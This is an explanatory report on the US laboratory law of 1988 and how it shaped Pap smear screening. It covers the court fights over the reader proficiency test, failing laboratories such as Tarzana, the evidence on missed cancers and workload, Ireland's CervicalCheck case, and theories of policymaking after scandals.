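(In its 1995 proposal HHS wrote that up to 80% of test slides could be abnormal, but both the appeals court and the department's own later account give 60% as the maximum.)

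A reader who missed lesions only when hurried could therefore pass easily. Readers also knew to expect abnormal slides because the test contained so many. At work, a person may find only one abnormal smear in 20 slides, and must still search the other 19 carefully.

HHS had said that the time limit in the 1992 rules came from a test used in Maryland and let people work at their normal pace. After the groups sued, Carlyn Collins of CDC explained the limit to the court in more detail. She said that a test with only 5% abnormal slides would have to be very long to cover the many kinds of abnormality. She added that abnormal slides take longer because the reader has to decide what is wrong, and that HHS had never assumed people normally read 100 slides a day.

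The extra abnormal slides alone can hardly account for the difference in pace. Suppose that a normal slide takes *n* minutes and an abnormal one takes *a* minutes. At the maximum working pace, with 5% of slides abnormal:

0.95*n* + 0.05*a* = 4.8

If 60% of the test slides are abnormal and the reader needs the full 12 minutes per slide:

0.4*n* + 0.6*a* = 12

Both equations hold only if a normal slide takes about 4 minutes and an abnormal one about 17. If 30% of the test slides are abnormal, an abnormal slide would have to take 32 minutes. The department's argument is much stronger for someone who reads 50 slides a day, or one every 9.6 minutes. An abnormal slide would then have to take 14 to 19 minutes, 1.5 to 2 times as long as a normal one. The defence of the test depended on most readers working well below the legal maximum.

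Kessler, the district court judge, rejected this in August 1995. She ruled that a laboratory could legally require 100 slides a day, so "normal working conditions" had to mean that number rather than a "normal pace." Collins had offered no studies or detailed reasoning. The rules also allowed HHS to announce every test in advance, although the original proposal had included at least one surprise test at each laboratory.

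Kessler also sided with the consumer groups on staff qualifications. She read the Act's compromise wording, "shall, as appropriate", as requiring HHS to consider the consequences of wrong results but letting it decide how. The complaint about the list of punished laboratories had become moot because HHS had promised to publish one. Kessler gave HHS 90 days to propose new rules on the other two matters and left the existing rules in force in the meantime.

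HHS appealed but obeyed the order on the reader test. In the Federal Register (1995), it proposed allowing 45 minutes for the ten slides. It assumed that a quarter of readers, more than 4,000 of about 16,600, would then fail at the first attempt. This was a guess, and test slides were harder than the usual mixture, but it was awkward for HHS because the department allowed people to read patients' slides at almost the same pace. Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments HHS received opposed the change.

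In May 1996 the appeals court took a different approach and reversed Kessler's decision on staff qualifications. Judge Wald, writing for three judges, asked first whether Congress had given a clear instruction. If it had not, the court would accept any reasonable interpretation by HHS, even if another seemed better. The court found that "shall, as appropriate" was not clear and that HHS had a reasonable explanation for leaving out the consequences of error. A wrong white blood cell count might delay treatment for leukaemia in one patient and make no difference to another who had a virus, so the laboratory could not know which staff to use without knowing why the doctor had ordered the test.

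But the judges did not uphold the reader test. Wald agreed that the words "to the extent practicable" gave HHS some freedom, but found its original explanation "simply too terse". Collins's explanation, which appeared only during the lawsuit, might have been good enough if HHS had included it when it made the rule, but courts must judge a rule on the reasons an agency gives at the time. The judges sent the matter back to HHS to explain the old test properly or write a new one. They also cancelled the order to hurry because Kessler had not found unreasonable delay or grave danger.

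HHS chose to explain, and in March 2000 it withdrew the 45-minute proposal and published a memorandum by Collins with much the same arguments as before. The new arguments were that the stain and the forms might be unfamiliar to readers and that the test would make them anxious. After seven years the test had not changed, and for most of that time hardly anyone outside Maryland had been taking it.

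### Why most readers went untested until 2005

The test used real glass slides, and HHS could not get enough of them. CDC estimated that a national programme needed 26,000 slides with agreed diagnoses. A slide cannot be copied, so it can be in only one place at a time, and its stain fades and its glass can break. HHS had already cut the planned test from 20 slides to ten, partly because of the shortage.

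HHS had expected professional bodies or states to run the tests, as they did for other laboratory work, but at first no organisation applied after HHS published the 1992 rules. In March 1993 CDC invited companies to bid for a contract to collect the slides, but received no bids. HHS reported that no programme had qualified by January 1994, and it postponed the enrolment deadline by a year. Wisconsin applied but withdrew because it could not find enough slides. Maryland won approval in 1994 to start testing the next year, but it did not have enough slides to test people nationwide.

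CDC spent much of the 1990s developing a test that used computer images, which anyone could copy. Early versions could show whether a reader recognised an abnormal cell, but not whether the reader would find it among thousands of normal ones. By 1999 CDC had a faster, laptop-based system that let users search a whole image, but the rules still required glass slides.

Meanwhile, CDC studied whether scores on such tests reflected readers' accuracy at work. Its contractor reread 500 recent slides for each of 85 readers and compared their accuracy on those slides with their scores on a glass-slide test and a computer test. Both scores correlated moderately with accuracy at work. The result supports testing, but it is less reliable than the 42,500 rereadings might suggest, because some readers' 500 slides did not include every kind of abnormality and the researchers had not had three pathologists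 confirm the correct answers.

In 1997 the College of American Pathologists applied to run a national programme, but for years its applications failed to meet the requirements. The Midwest Institute for Medical Education, a smaller organisation, won approval in 2004, and CMS required readers nationwide to take part from January 2005, 15 years after the Act's deadline. CMS also delayed other parts of the 1992 rules, extending the transition periods for some quality control requirements and directors' qualifications four times, until the end of 2002.

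Readers needed 90% to pass the test, and anyone who called a high-grade lesion or cancer normal failed automatically. After a second failure, a reader needed extra training and a colleague had to recheck all their new slides. After a third failure, they had to stop reading Pap smears until they had completed 35 hours of education and passed another test.

In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006) objected to the testing rules on behalf of a group of cytology organisations. They wanted the test held every five years instead of annually. They also wanted it to grade laboratories rather than individuals, because readers normally consult colleagues about difficult slides. They argued that agreement among three pathologists did not make a slide a fair test. In one workshop, 94% of participants correctly identified one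 low-grade slide, but only 67% correctly identified another.

They were right that a ten-slide test does not reliably separate good readers from poor ones. If the test includes two high-grade slides, a good reader who misses 5% of such slides has about a 10% chance of failing because of them, while a poor reader who misses 20% has a 64% chance of getting both right. But testing laboratories as a whole would probably have hidden differences between groups of readers. CMS pointed out that in Maryland some groups failed more often than others, including pathologists who worked without cytotechnologists.

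In September 2005, 103 members of the House asked HHS to suspend the test. CMS refused because the Act plainly required HHS to test individuals. In December, the House passed a bill to halt testing for a year and rewrite the rules, but the Senate did not act on it. Later bills to replace the test with annual training also stalled.

### Costs and the doctors' campaign for an exemption

HCFA estimated that the 1992 rules would cost $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion a year. Mahkorn describes this in one place as the cost to doctors' offices and in another as the increase in the nation's total health spending. If the estimate covered all 4.2 billion laboratory tests that Americans had each year, it came to 29 to 50 cents a test, but HCFA expected an increase of more than a dollar a test in many doctors' offices.

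HHS estimated that testing individual Pap smear readers would cost $10.4 million to $16.1 million a year, not counting the slides. That would have been less than 1% of the total cost of the rules. Most of the money went to general requirements for laboratories of every kind, while the individual testing, one of the measures most closely tied to the scandal, had not been put into effect.

Doctors with small laboratories objected most strongly. The Texas Medical Association calculated that the rules cost each office an average of $10,000 a year. A doctor who did an occasional test for glandular fever had to run two control samples alongside it, which tripled the cost. Some doctors stopped testing in their offices, which Mahkorn argued would delay treatment. In a 1994 opinion survey of Texas doctors, who had to pay for the rules, 68% said that the law had not improved quality and 7% said that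 it had. The survey did not measure the accuracy of tests.

Their best argument was that some easy tests did not qualify for a waiver. HHS classed rapid tests for strep throat as moderately complex. Mahkorn cites a 1992 study in which sixth and seventh graders, aged about 11 to 13, read the instructions and performed the test with 95% to 100% accuracy on their first attempt. HHS had scored each procedure by its difficulty, but according to Mahkorn the people who assigned the scores had read only the package inserts and had not tried the tests.

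Others in Washington thought HHS was moving too slowly. In 1993, staff of John Dingell's House subcommittee planned to talk to the incoming head of HCFA about delays in classifying tests and approving private accreditors, according to The Gray Sheet's *Rep. Dingell oversight of CLIA*. Early drafts of President Clinton's health care plan that year would have relaxed the rules, but the administration dropped the idea. Mahkorn blames this on concessions to liberals in Congress.

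In 1995, after Republicans won control of Congress, Representative Bill Archer of Texas introduced a bill to exempt laboratories in doctors' offices. Archer chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, which has jurisdiction over much of Medicare. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, also of Texas, introduced a similar bill in the Senate. Neither bill became law.

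## After the law: were fewer cancers missed?

Nobody has established whether CLIA 1988 reduced the number of cancers that laboratories missed, because no one measured miss rates the same way before and after the law. Inspectors kept finding seriously deficient laboratories for years, partly because they had begun to reread slides.

### The Tarzana laboratory

The largest failure came to light in January 1989, three months after Reagan signed the law and before its rules for Pap smears took effect. Federal inspectors reread a random sample of 1,258 smears from Central Pathology Services in Tarzana, California, and found errors in as many as 12%. The laboratory handled almost 700,000 smears a year, more than half of those taken in Southern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Citing Public Safety, State Shuts Down Pap Test Lab*, the laboratory required full-time staff to read 100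 slides a day and paid them $1 for each extra slide. HHS stopped Medicare and Medicaid payments for its smears.

In March, California sent 20 inspectors, who reread another 1,103 slides and judged 21% of the results wrong. Kenneth Kizer, the state's health director, ordered the laboratory to close in April. The Los Angeles Times' *Measure on Pap Smear Standards Advances* (1989) misstated the findings, and the newspaper later corrected them. The reviewers had found 143 cases in which the laboratory failed to diagnose possible signs of disease. In 123 cases they saw conditions that are often linked to cancer and need follow-up, but they found no cancers. The laboratory disputed the results, and its lawyer put its error rate at about 3%.

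The state's figures are suspiciously high. The 123 cases make up 11% of the sample, whereas typical laboratories reported only about 6.6% of all smears as abnormal, including doubtful ones, in a survey that the College of American Pathologists (1999) cited to Congress. Reviewers who knew that the laboratory was under suspicion may have counted borderline slides as misses. But even if only a quarter of the 123 were real misses, the laboratory was wrongly reassuring almost 20,000 women a year.

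Central Pathology said it had passed more than 20 annual inspections. State inspectors did not look at slides on these visits, and Kizer admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *State Seeks to Revoke Pap Lab’s License* that he had not known this. The case partly supports William Hamlin's argument that regulators could have closed the Pap mills without a new law. Officials stopped the laboratory's work within about three months once someone reread the slides, but Kizer needed a judge's approval to revoke its licence and worried that it might reopen.

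The closure also caused problems for patients. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Shutdown Causes Backlog in Processing Pap Smear Tests* reported that other laboratories were soon turning work away. At Koss's limit of 12,000 smears a year per reader, 700,000 smears would need 58 full-time readers, and California had had only nine students in training the year before. An affiliated company wrote to nearly 15,000 doctors offering to pay for the rereading of five years of smears, but left the doctors to decide whether to tell their patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears*. The state sued for more than $3 million. The laboratory's owner, the pathologist Allen Levy, still found a buyer who agreed to pay $85 million for part of his other laboratory business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Central Diagnostic Lab to Sell Western Unit for $85 Million*.

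The Tarzana case changed the debate in California. Governor George Deukmejian had vetoed a bill on Pap smear standards in 1988, saying there was no evidence that unreliable tests were hurting women in the state. In May 1989 the Assembly passed a similar bill 55 to 9.

### Later failures and who found them

HCFA imposed its first sanctions under CLIA 1988 on two laboratories, according to The Gray Sheet. Pioneer Medical Laboratories in New Jersey had invented patients' results and quality control records. Stroink Pathology Laboratories in Illinois had deficiencies in its Pap smear work and lost permission to do any cytology. Between 1992 and 1994, HCFA closed ten cytology laboratories, less than 1% of those with certificates, because it judged them a threat to public health.

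Poor work also occurred outside the cheap commercial laboratories. In 1993 a HCFA survey found substantial deficiencies at Newport Hospital's laboratory in Rhode Island. Helene Lewis of Newport died of cervical cancer that year after the hospital had misread four of her smears over eight years, according to the Warwick Post's *Serpa Bill Aims to Replace Lab Licenses’ Public Health Protections*. The state then added safeguards to its licensing rules for laboratory workers.

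Newport Hospital temporarily closed its laboratory and reviewed almost 30,000 slides. CDC reports that 99.4% of the results had been correct, but this is another accuracy figure that doesn't show what share of abnormal smears were missed. The other 0.6% is about 180 slides. If all of these were missed abnormalities and the laboratory had correctly reported 5% of its smears as abnormal, its false-negative rate was about 11%, which is ordinary. If it had correctly reported only 2% as abnormal, the rate was about 23%, high enough for CDC to recommend an investigation.

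In its 1997 advice on closures, CDC used Newport as an example of why rereading all of a laboratory's slides is rarely worthwhile. It preferred offering women a new smear, which shows their present condition and can reveal lesions that the old sample missed. Health departments also needed a plan for where doctors would send their slides after a closure, because nearby laboratories might not have the capacity to take them.

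Federal inspectors documented the problems at Tarzana and Newport. In two later Pennsylvania cases, patients raised the alarm through lawsuits. The Associated Press reported in 2004 that a third woman had sued Magee-Women's Hospital in Pittsburgh over its handling of smears, alleging that it had certified thousands of smears that no doctor had reviewed. In 2015 another hospital began reviewing at least 500 slides after a woman claimed that a pathologist had misread her tests for five years, according to G2 Intelligence's *Pittsburgh Hospital Reviewing Pap Tests After Lawsuit* (2015). Private insurers and reporters do not seem to have discovered any of these failures, although the publicity of 1987 may have prompted the Tarzana inspection.

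### Did inspections show that laboratories improved?

Starting in 1989, HCFA paid a contractor to make special visits to some cytology laboratories and reread a sample of their slides. CDC published the results.

| Fiscal years | Laboratories visited | With serious deficiencies | Expelled from Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1990 | 41 | 18 (44%) | 5 (12%) |
| 1991–1992 | 41 | 19 (46%) | 3 (7%) |
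| 1993–1994 | 72 | 30 (42%) | 8 (11%) |
| 1995–1996 | 109 | 41 (38%) | 4 (4%) |

HCFA officials presented the decline in serious deficiencies as a sign of better performance, according to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee's *Summary Report* (1999). The evidence for this is weak. With so few laboratories, a difference as large as that between 44% and 38% would arise by chance about half the time if nothing had changed. HCFA also chose some laboratories at random and others because of complaints, and the mix may have changed as visits increased. Two committee members warned that inspection statistics might not reflect a laboratory's real quality.

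The contractor reread at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly slides, with a minimum of 100. If 5% of smears are abnormal and a laboratory misses a fifth of them, a sample of 100 slides would contain one missed case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The visits could identify a very bad laboratory but could not reliably distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

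Such visits were also rare. About 3,700 cytology laboratories were registered in 1997, and at the 1995–1996 rate each would be visited once every almost 70 years on average. Judy Yost of HCFA told the committee that the agency's ordinary inspectors usually had no special expertise in cytology, although Congress had wanted periodic inspections by people who could judge cytology work.

### A forecast from 1992

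The most direct attempt to estimate the law's effect on cancer was *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* (1992), a computer simulation published in *Medical Care* three months after most of the rules took effect. It used a model of how cervical disease develops and how screening detects it, developed by the physician and mathematician David Eddy. The researchers added a second model to account for women who would stop having smears if the price rose. They took the false-negative rate and women's sensitivity to price from published studies, then tested the full range of predictions about how the rules would affect accuracy and cost.

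If the rules reduced the false-negative rate from 15% to 5% and no one gave up screening, the rules would prevent 66 invasive cancers for every 100,000 women of average risk who were screened. If price moderately reduced access, the rules would prevent only 11 for every 100,000 eligible women, because lost screening would cancel about five-sixths of the benefit.

A rough calculation shows how easily the balance could tip. If the benefit is proportional to the improvement in accuracy, each percentage point prevents 6.6 cancers, and lost screening causes 55:

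break-even improvement = 55 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 8.3 percentage points

Reducing the false-negative rate from 15% to about 7% would therefore only offset the cancers caused by lost screening. If the rate fell only to 10%, the rules would prevent 33 cancers but cause 55 through lost screening. Depending on the assumptions, the simulation showed that the rules could greatly reduce or greatly increase invasive cancers, especially among high-risk and uninsured women. The researchers wanted the government to delay the rules until someone had measured the false-negative rate more accurately.

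The forecast depended on guesses about both accuracy and price. The improvement to 5% was optimistic, because CDC regarded that as the lowest rate human readers could achieve. The modeled regulations also included testing individual readers and retraining those who failed, but this did not start nationally until 2005. Any effect the 1992 rules had on accuracy in the 1990s therefore came almost entirely from their other requirements.

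### How many abnormal slides did laboratories still miss?

The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from studies that used different methods.

| Evidence | Share of abnormal slides missed |
|---|---|
| Rereading at two university medical centers, published in 1987 | 30% |
| Trials for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in high-quality laboratories, cited in 1999 | about 15% |
| CDC's study of 85 readers in the 1990s, high-grade lesions only | about 17%, by a rough estimate |

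The last figure is an inference from what a member of the federal advisory committee told a meeting in 1999. CDC's contractor reread 42,500 smears and found 43 high-grade lesions on slides that the original readers had called normal, though no pathologist had confirmed these lesions. If the original readers had correctly found high-grade lesions in 0.5% of the smears, the typical national rate, they found about 212 and missed 43 of about 255.

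The lower figures from the 1990s may reflect real improvement. But the studies counted different kinds of abnormality, and the FDA trials took place in laboratories that were probably better than average.

The College of American Pathologists argued in 1999 that no law could reduce the false-negative rate below 5%, a share it called "irreducible". It cited several large rereading studies in which even high-quality laboratories missed at least that share of abnormal slides. Some minimum is plausible, since experts disagree about difficult slides.

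However, the College also said that laboratories in the FDA trials missed about 15% at the first reading. By its own figures, good laboratories were missing three times the 5% it considered irreducible, so a law could still have made a difference. The 5% comes from having a second person reread slides. Because a second reader overlooks some of the same cells, the true minimum for one person reading a slide once may be higher.

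Serious errors seem to have been rare in some hospitals after the law. Raab, Grzybicki and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency and outcome of cervical cancer prevention failures in the United States*, studied 1,646,580 Pap tests from four hospital systems between 1998 and 2004. They found 5,278 large disagreements between a Pap test and a later biopsy, or 0.321% of all tests. About half arose in the Pap test and the rest in colposcopy. Over the seven years, the Pap tests missed about nine squamous cancers, the most common type of cervical cancer, or one in every 187,786 tests.

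AHRQ PSNet (2012), a patient safety website run by a US government research agency, called this a remarkably low number of missed cancers. The figure has the same limitation as other percentages of all tests. The study could also count a failure only if a woman later had a biopsy, so it excluded women who didn't have one because of a false normal result. The study has no data from before 1988.

### Does reading faster make people miss more?

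In 1989 Koss could cite hardly any evidence on this. Better evidence came about two decades later, from laboratories using a new technology in which a computer scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas for a person to examine. If these areas look normal, the person reports the smear as normal. If not, they examine the whole slide.

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed individual readers who used this system in 2010 as their workload increased. Their accuracy fell significantly when they read more than 100 slides a day. Elsheikh later described a review by Renshaw and others of all the studies that compared this system with searching slides by eye alone. In that review, workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. From 60 to 103, readers using the system found more high-grade lesions than those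 searching by eye alone, but above 103 this advantage disappeared.

These results support the idea behind a legal limit on workload and suggest that Bogdanich was right to worry about speed. They do not show that 100 slides a day is the right limit for someone searching an entire slide without a computer. They also cast doubt on the FDA's decision to allow 200 computer-assisted slides a day. That limit leaves 2.4 minutes for each slide in an eight-hour day, about the pace that reporters condemned in 1987, although the cytotechnologist has much less to look at. The FDA has since clarified that the 200 applies only to slides that need no full examination. An article in CAP Today still called the limits for computer-assisted reading "certainly too high for most cytotechnologists to achieve."

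Most laboratories may not have come close to the limit. In comments to the federal advisory committee, the American Society for Clinical Pathology cited a 2011 study of 67 laboratories in New York (ASCP 2012). In 59, readers examined no more than 50 to 69 slides a day, and only three reported more than 90. These counts are far below the 160 to 240 that reporters and specialists described in 1987, but those figures were impressions of the worst laboratories, and New York had unusually strict rules even before the federal law.

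### Why cancer statistics cannot settle the question

Deaths from cervical cancer continued to fall after 1988, but they had been falling for decades. The other methods of finding and preventing the disease also changed. Chatterjee, Hingway and Hiwale (2024), in *Evolution of Pathological Techniques for the Screening of Cervical Cancer*, and *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* date the main changes:

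| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1988 | A new reporting system begins to replace Papanicolaou's five classes |
| 1996 and 1999 | The FDA approves two liquid-based methods, in which the laboratory washes cells into a fluid and deposits a thin, clean layer on the slide |
| 2003 and 2008 | The FDA approves two computer systems that select areas of a slide for a person to examine |
| 2003 | Experts recommend adding a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, for women of 30 and over |
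| 2014 | The FDA approves HPV testing without a Pap smear as a first test |

HPV vaccination then began to prevent precancerous lesions in younger women. Any of these changes could have had a larger effect than the law. In an Australian study of 55,164 women, computer-assisted reading of liquid-based slides found 1.3 more high-grade abnormalities per 1,000 women than the conventional smear, according to Imaging Technology News. Typical American laboratories reported about five per 1,000 in 1999.

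Even a large improvement in laboratories would reduce the national number of invasive cervical cancers only slightly. In the Alberta study, laboratory errors played a part in 17% of these cancers. If the same share applied to the 13,700 American cases estimated for 1998, halving those errors would have prevented at most about 1,200 cancers, or 8.5%. A gradual drop of that size would be hard to distinguish from the decline already under way.

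A recent case in Northern Ireland shows that cancer statistics are a poor guide to the accuracy of individual slide readers. Atherton (2026), in *Summary Report on Issues Related to Northern Ireland Cervical Screening Programme (NICSP)*, reviewed investigations of a laboratory where several overworked readers had apparently fallen short of national accuracy targets for years. Cancer rates, stage at diagnosis and deaths in the area it served did not differ statistically from those elsewhere. Atherton found this somewhat reassuring, but wrote that "only an egregious programmatic failure" would alter the overall figures.

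Four of these readers had done the first screening of slides from 17,425 women. Other laboratories reread those slides, agreed with 96% of the original results and found no missed cancers. The readers' earlier scores may have been misleadingly low because their laboratory gave every slide a second full reading, which probably found more of the first reader's mistakes than the usual quick check would have. The review also found disagreement about how to calculate the readers' accuracy.

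Doctors in the United States now use the Pap test alongside HPV testing or to decide which women with a positive HPV result need further examination. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, published in July 2026, describes cytology as still integral to screening. It examines a recently approved digital system that photographs a slide and presents a gallery of the cells most likely to matter.

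The federal limit remains 100 slides a day for conventional reading, while New York's is 80, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026).

### Prices and poor women's access

Critics predicted that the law would make smears too expensive for the women who most needed them. Reason reported in 1993 that the average price in New York had risen from $10 to $30 since 1988, when the state introduced similar rules. Planned Parenthood, which runs women's health clinics, thought the price might reach $50 nationwide. Marshall Austin, a pathologist in South Carolina, said a poor woman who had to choose between groceries and a Pap smear would buy the groceries.

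A rise in price is plausible, since the law was meant to stop laboratories from reading slides too fast, and slower reading costs more. But part of the increase may have been a correction, because earlier prices had never covered careful work. In 1999 the College of American Pathologists put the cost of a smear at $13 to $17 in most laboratories, well below $50, although patients may have paid a mark-up. Medicare paid at most $7.15, so laboratories lost money on each of those smears. The College was lobbying for higher payments, but Congress had also expressed concern about the gap between cost and payment.

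There is little sign that large numbers of women stopped having smears. In a 1997 Gallup survey that the College commissioned, slightly more than half of women aged 50 or older had had a smear in the past year. In 1973 nearly half of all women over 17 had reported one. The age groups differ, and the comparison could hide a decline among poor women. *Reason* also suggested that the long fall in deaths might soon reverse, but the estimate for 1998 was 4,900, compared with the figure of about 7,000 a year that the *Los Angeles Times* had given in 1989.

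Poor women had inadequate access to screening with or without the law. CDC ran a free screening programme for uninsured women, but in 1999 it had enough money to reach only 15% of them, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Women's Health* (1999). None of this evidence isolates the law's effect, and the simulation's assumption about lost screening remains untested.

### Lawsuits and recruitment

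By 1999, Pap smears were the leading cause of liability for pathologists and laboratories, according to the College of American Pathologists. Advertisements encouraged women with cervical cancer to sue. The College complained that the public expected perfection, and it published guidelines under which a missed abnormality alone would not prove negligence.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe the lawsuits as a consequence of CLIA 1988. The law may have helped plaintiffs by requiring laboratories to keep slides for five years and to review a woman's earlier normal smears after a serious result. But patients had sued over misread smears since at least 1971, and the press coverage that led to the law also alerted women to laboratory mistakes. Nobody has separated the effect of the law from that of the publicity. Lawsuits also prompted the review of old slides in Pennsylvania in 2015, a benefit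 that the College did not mention.

It is equally hard to blame the law for the shortage of cytotechnologists, because training schools were already closing before 1987. Workload limits did increase the number of readers that laboratories needed, and some people in Virginia thought the scandal had made the job less attractive. The shortage persists in 2026, and *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* also attributes the strain on laboratories to more screening, wider duties and demands for quick results. In Northern Ireland, Atherton blamed recruitment problems partly on the delayed move to HPV testing, which left the old service fragile.

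### CervicalCheck and the Texas laboratory

A case in Ireland later tested the reputation of American laboratories. CervicalCheck, the Irish national screening programme, sent many of its slides to the United States. In 2011 Vicky Phelan received an incorrect smear result. An internal audit found the error in 2014, but no one told her until 2017, when she had cancer. In 2018 she settled a lawsuit against Clinical Pathology Laboratories of Austin, Texas, for €2.5 million, and the case became a national scandal.

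Thomas Wheeler, a Houston pathologist who worked with the company, argued that Ireland had asked for a lower standard of testing than American women received. In The Irish Times' *HSE cervical screening standards lower than those in US*, he said that American doctors also tested women over 30 for HPV, and that even when they used only the smear, they repeated it every year. Ireland paid only for a smear every three years.

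Wheeler was right that adding an HPV test finds more disease, and Ireland was already planning to introduce it. But HPV testing and yearly smears were matters of medical advice and of what the Irish programme bought. CLIA 1988 requires neither, so it would not have caught more of the errors.

The official inquiry also rejected the comparison. Scally (2019), in *Scoping Inquiry into the CervicalCheck Screening Programme*, pointed out that official American advice was to screen every three or five years, because yearly smears led to unnecessary and sometimes harmful treatment. Irish contracts were also stricter in requiring two people to read every slide before the laboratory could report it as normal, whereas in the United States about 90% of slides had only one reader.

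Scally's claim that double reading reduces false negatives "hugely" is probably too strong. If one reader misses 15% of abnormal slides and a second catches 30% of those, as in the trial that Renshaw and colleagues cited, together they still miss 10.5%.

The inquiry found no evidence that any laboratory had provided a service below the accepted standard in its own country. It considered the American and international accreditation schemes comparable. The programme's oversight was much worse. Officials first told Scally that six laboratories had read Irish slides, but the final count was 16, including 12 in the United States. The companies had used many of these laboratories without the written permission their contracts required. Scally also thought the programme had come to put price ahead of quality when it awarded contracts.

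A panel led by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then reread the slides of women who had developed cancer. It disagreed with the original result for 308 of 1,034 women, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review*. The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review* reported that the panel believed about half of these women had missed a chance to prevent their cancer or find it earlier because of the errors, and that 12 of them had died. The panel said its findings were in line with those of a larger English audit and that women could have confidence in the programme.

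The results for individual slides are less reassuring. Oireachtas (2019), a record from the Irish parliament, compares slides that CervicalCheck had originally reported as negative with those in the English audit:

| Result on rereading | CervicalCheck | English audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 55% | 51% |
| Low-grade abnormality | almost 15% | around 20% |
| High-grade abnormality | 30% | just under 20% |

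The Irish programme had slightly more of its negative results confirmed, but a larger share were serious misses. The difference may reflect stricter reviewers or a different mix of patients. Every woman in the comparison had cancer and the reviewers knew it, so these percentages are not false-negative rates and do not measure how often the laboratories missed disease among all the women they screened. Scally concluded that it was impossible to compare the laboratories' clinical effectiveness reliably.

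## What research on laws made after scandals predicts

CLIA 1988 followed a familiar pattern in which a public scandal led to congressional hearings and a law within about a year. Scholars disagree about how much scandals contribute to such laws and whether the laws are any good. They developed their main theories largely by studying other subjects, such as oil spills, medicines and banking, so the laboratory law is a fair test of those theories, though a single case provides only limited evidence.

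### Proposals waiting for a problem

The political scientist John Kingdon published the most widely used theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises it as three separate "streams": problems that compete for officials' attention, ideas for policies, and political conditions. Occasionally a "policy window" opens briefly, and someone can join the three. Kingdon called people who put time, energy and money into joining them "policy entrepreneurs".

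In this theory the solution often exists before the problem. Kingdon drew on an older model of organisations in which people develop solutions for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or expanding their unit, according to a passage quoted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Most policy windows close without being used. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that it helps to have proposals ready because officials' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a policy from scratch.

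Kingdon's theory predicts that the main parts of CLIA 1988 should be older than the scandal, and they are. The Senate had passed a laboratory bill in 1976, CDC had drafted national proficiency tests by August 1987, and independent laboratories were already lobbying for rules on doctors' offices. New York already tested individual slide readers, and California limited how many slides they could read each day.

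The theory also helps explain why testing individual readers took until 2005. Congress had a model in New York, but nobody had enough glass slides for a national test. Kingdon's original theory, however, covers only how an issue reaches the agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats implementation as a distinct phase, in which a policy can still fail after lawmakers adopt it.

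Once the law existed, other people brought their own proposals to it. *Framing utility* (Sturdy, 2022) describes how medical geneticists did so. In 1989 researchers identified a mutation that allowed laboratories to test anyone for the cystic fibrosis gene. The test found about 70% of carriers, so it would identify both partners in only about half of at-risk couples (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Geneticists had also worried since the 1970s that patients would misunderstand even accurate results.

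When HCFA asked for comments on how to carry out CLIA 1988, the geneticists urged it to require specialist staff and to test how well laboratories explained results. They made the same case at a House hearing in July 1992, where one of them, Tony Holtzman, asked for a separate category for genetic tests. According to Sturdy, these efforts had only a limited effect on regulation, but they are a clear example of people using a new opportunity to promote an existing proposal.

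Kingdon's theory is hard to prove wrong because a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment behind almost any law. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the theory, but they also report complaints that researchers use its terms loosely and define them differently. The failed bill of 1976 shows the difficulty. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress then, as they did in 1988, and senators had a bill and evidence of fraud. The main sign that the moment was not fully favourable is that the bill failed.

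### A sudden event and someone to use it

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and officials pay attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, while the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less effect. Birkland writes in a later paper that an event gives advocates more effective arguments. Its effect therefore depends partly on whether organised groups are there to make them.

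Misread Pap smears do not quite fit this definition, because they harmed women one at a time, over many years, and the only sudden event was the publication of the story. Kingdon also found health policy less sensitive to crises than transport policy, according to course notes by Mowl.

Organised groups used the Pap smear story, but they were not mainly groups of patients. Independent laboratories wanted the government to regulate the doctors' offices that were taking their business, federal auditors wanted authority over the same offices, and both got what they wanted. Women who had smears were poorly organised, and in California the best-organised groups opposed strict limits on slide reading. Birkland's emphasis on groups helps explain why a scandal about Pap smears produced rules for blood tests in family doctors' offices.

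A similar exposé might attract less attention today. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google searches to compare public interest in 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Interest fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. This is weak evidence about newspaper investigations, since hurricanes differ in strength and people's search habits change.

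Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin studied the best-known American example of a law that followed deaths, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The drug law of 1906 allowed companies to sell new medicines without government approval. Congress changed this in the 1938 act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed in June.

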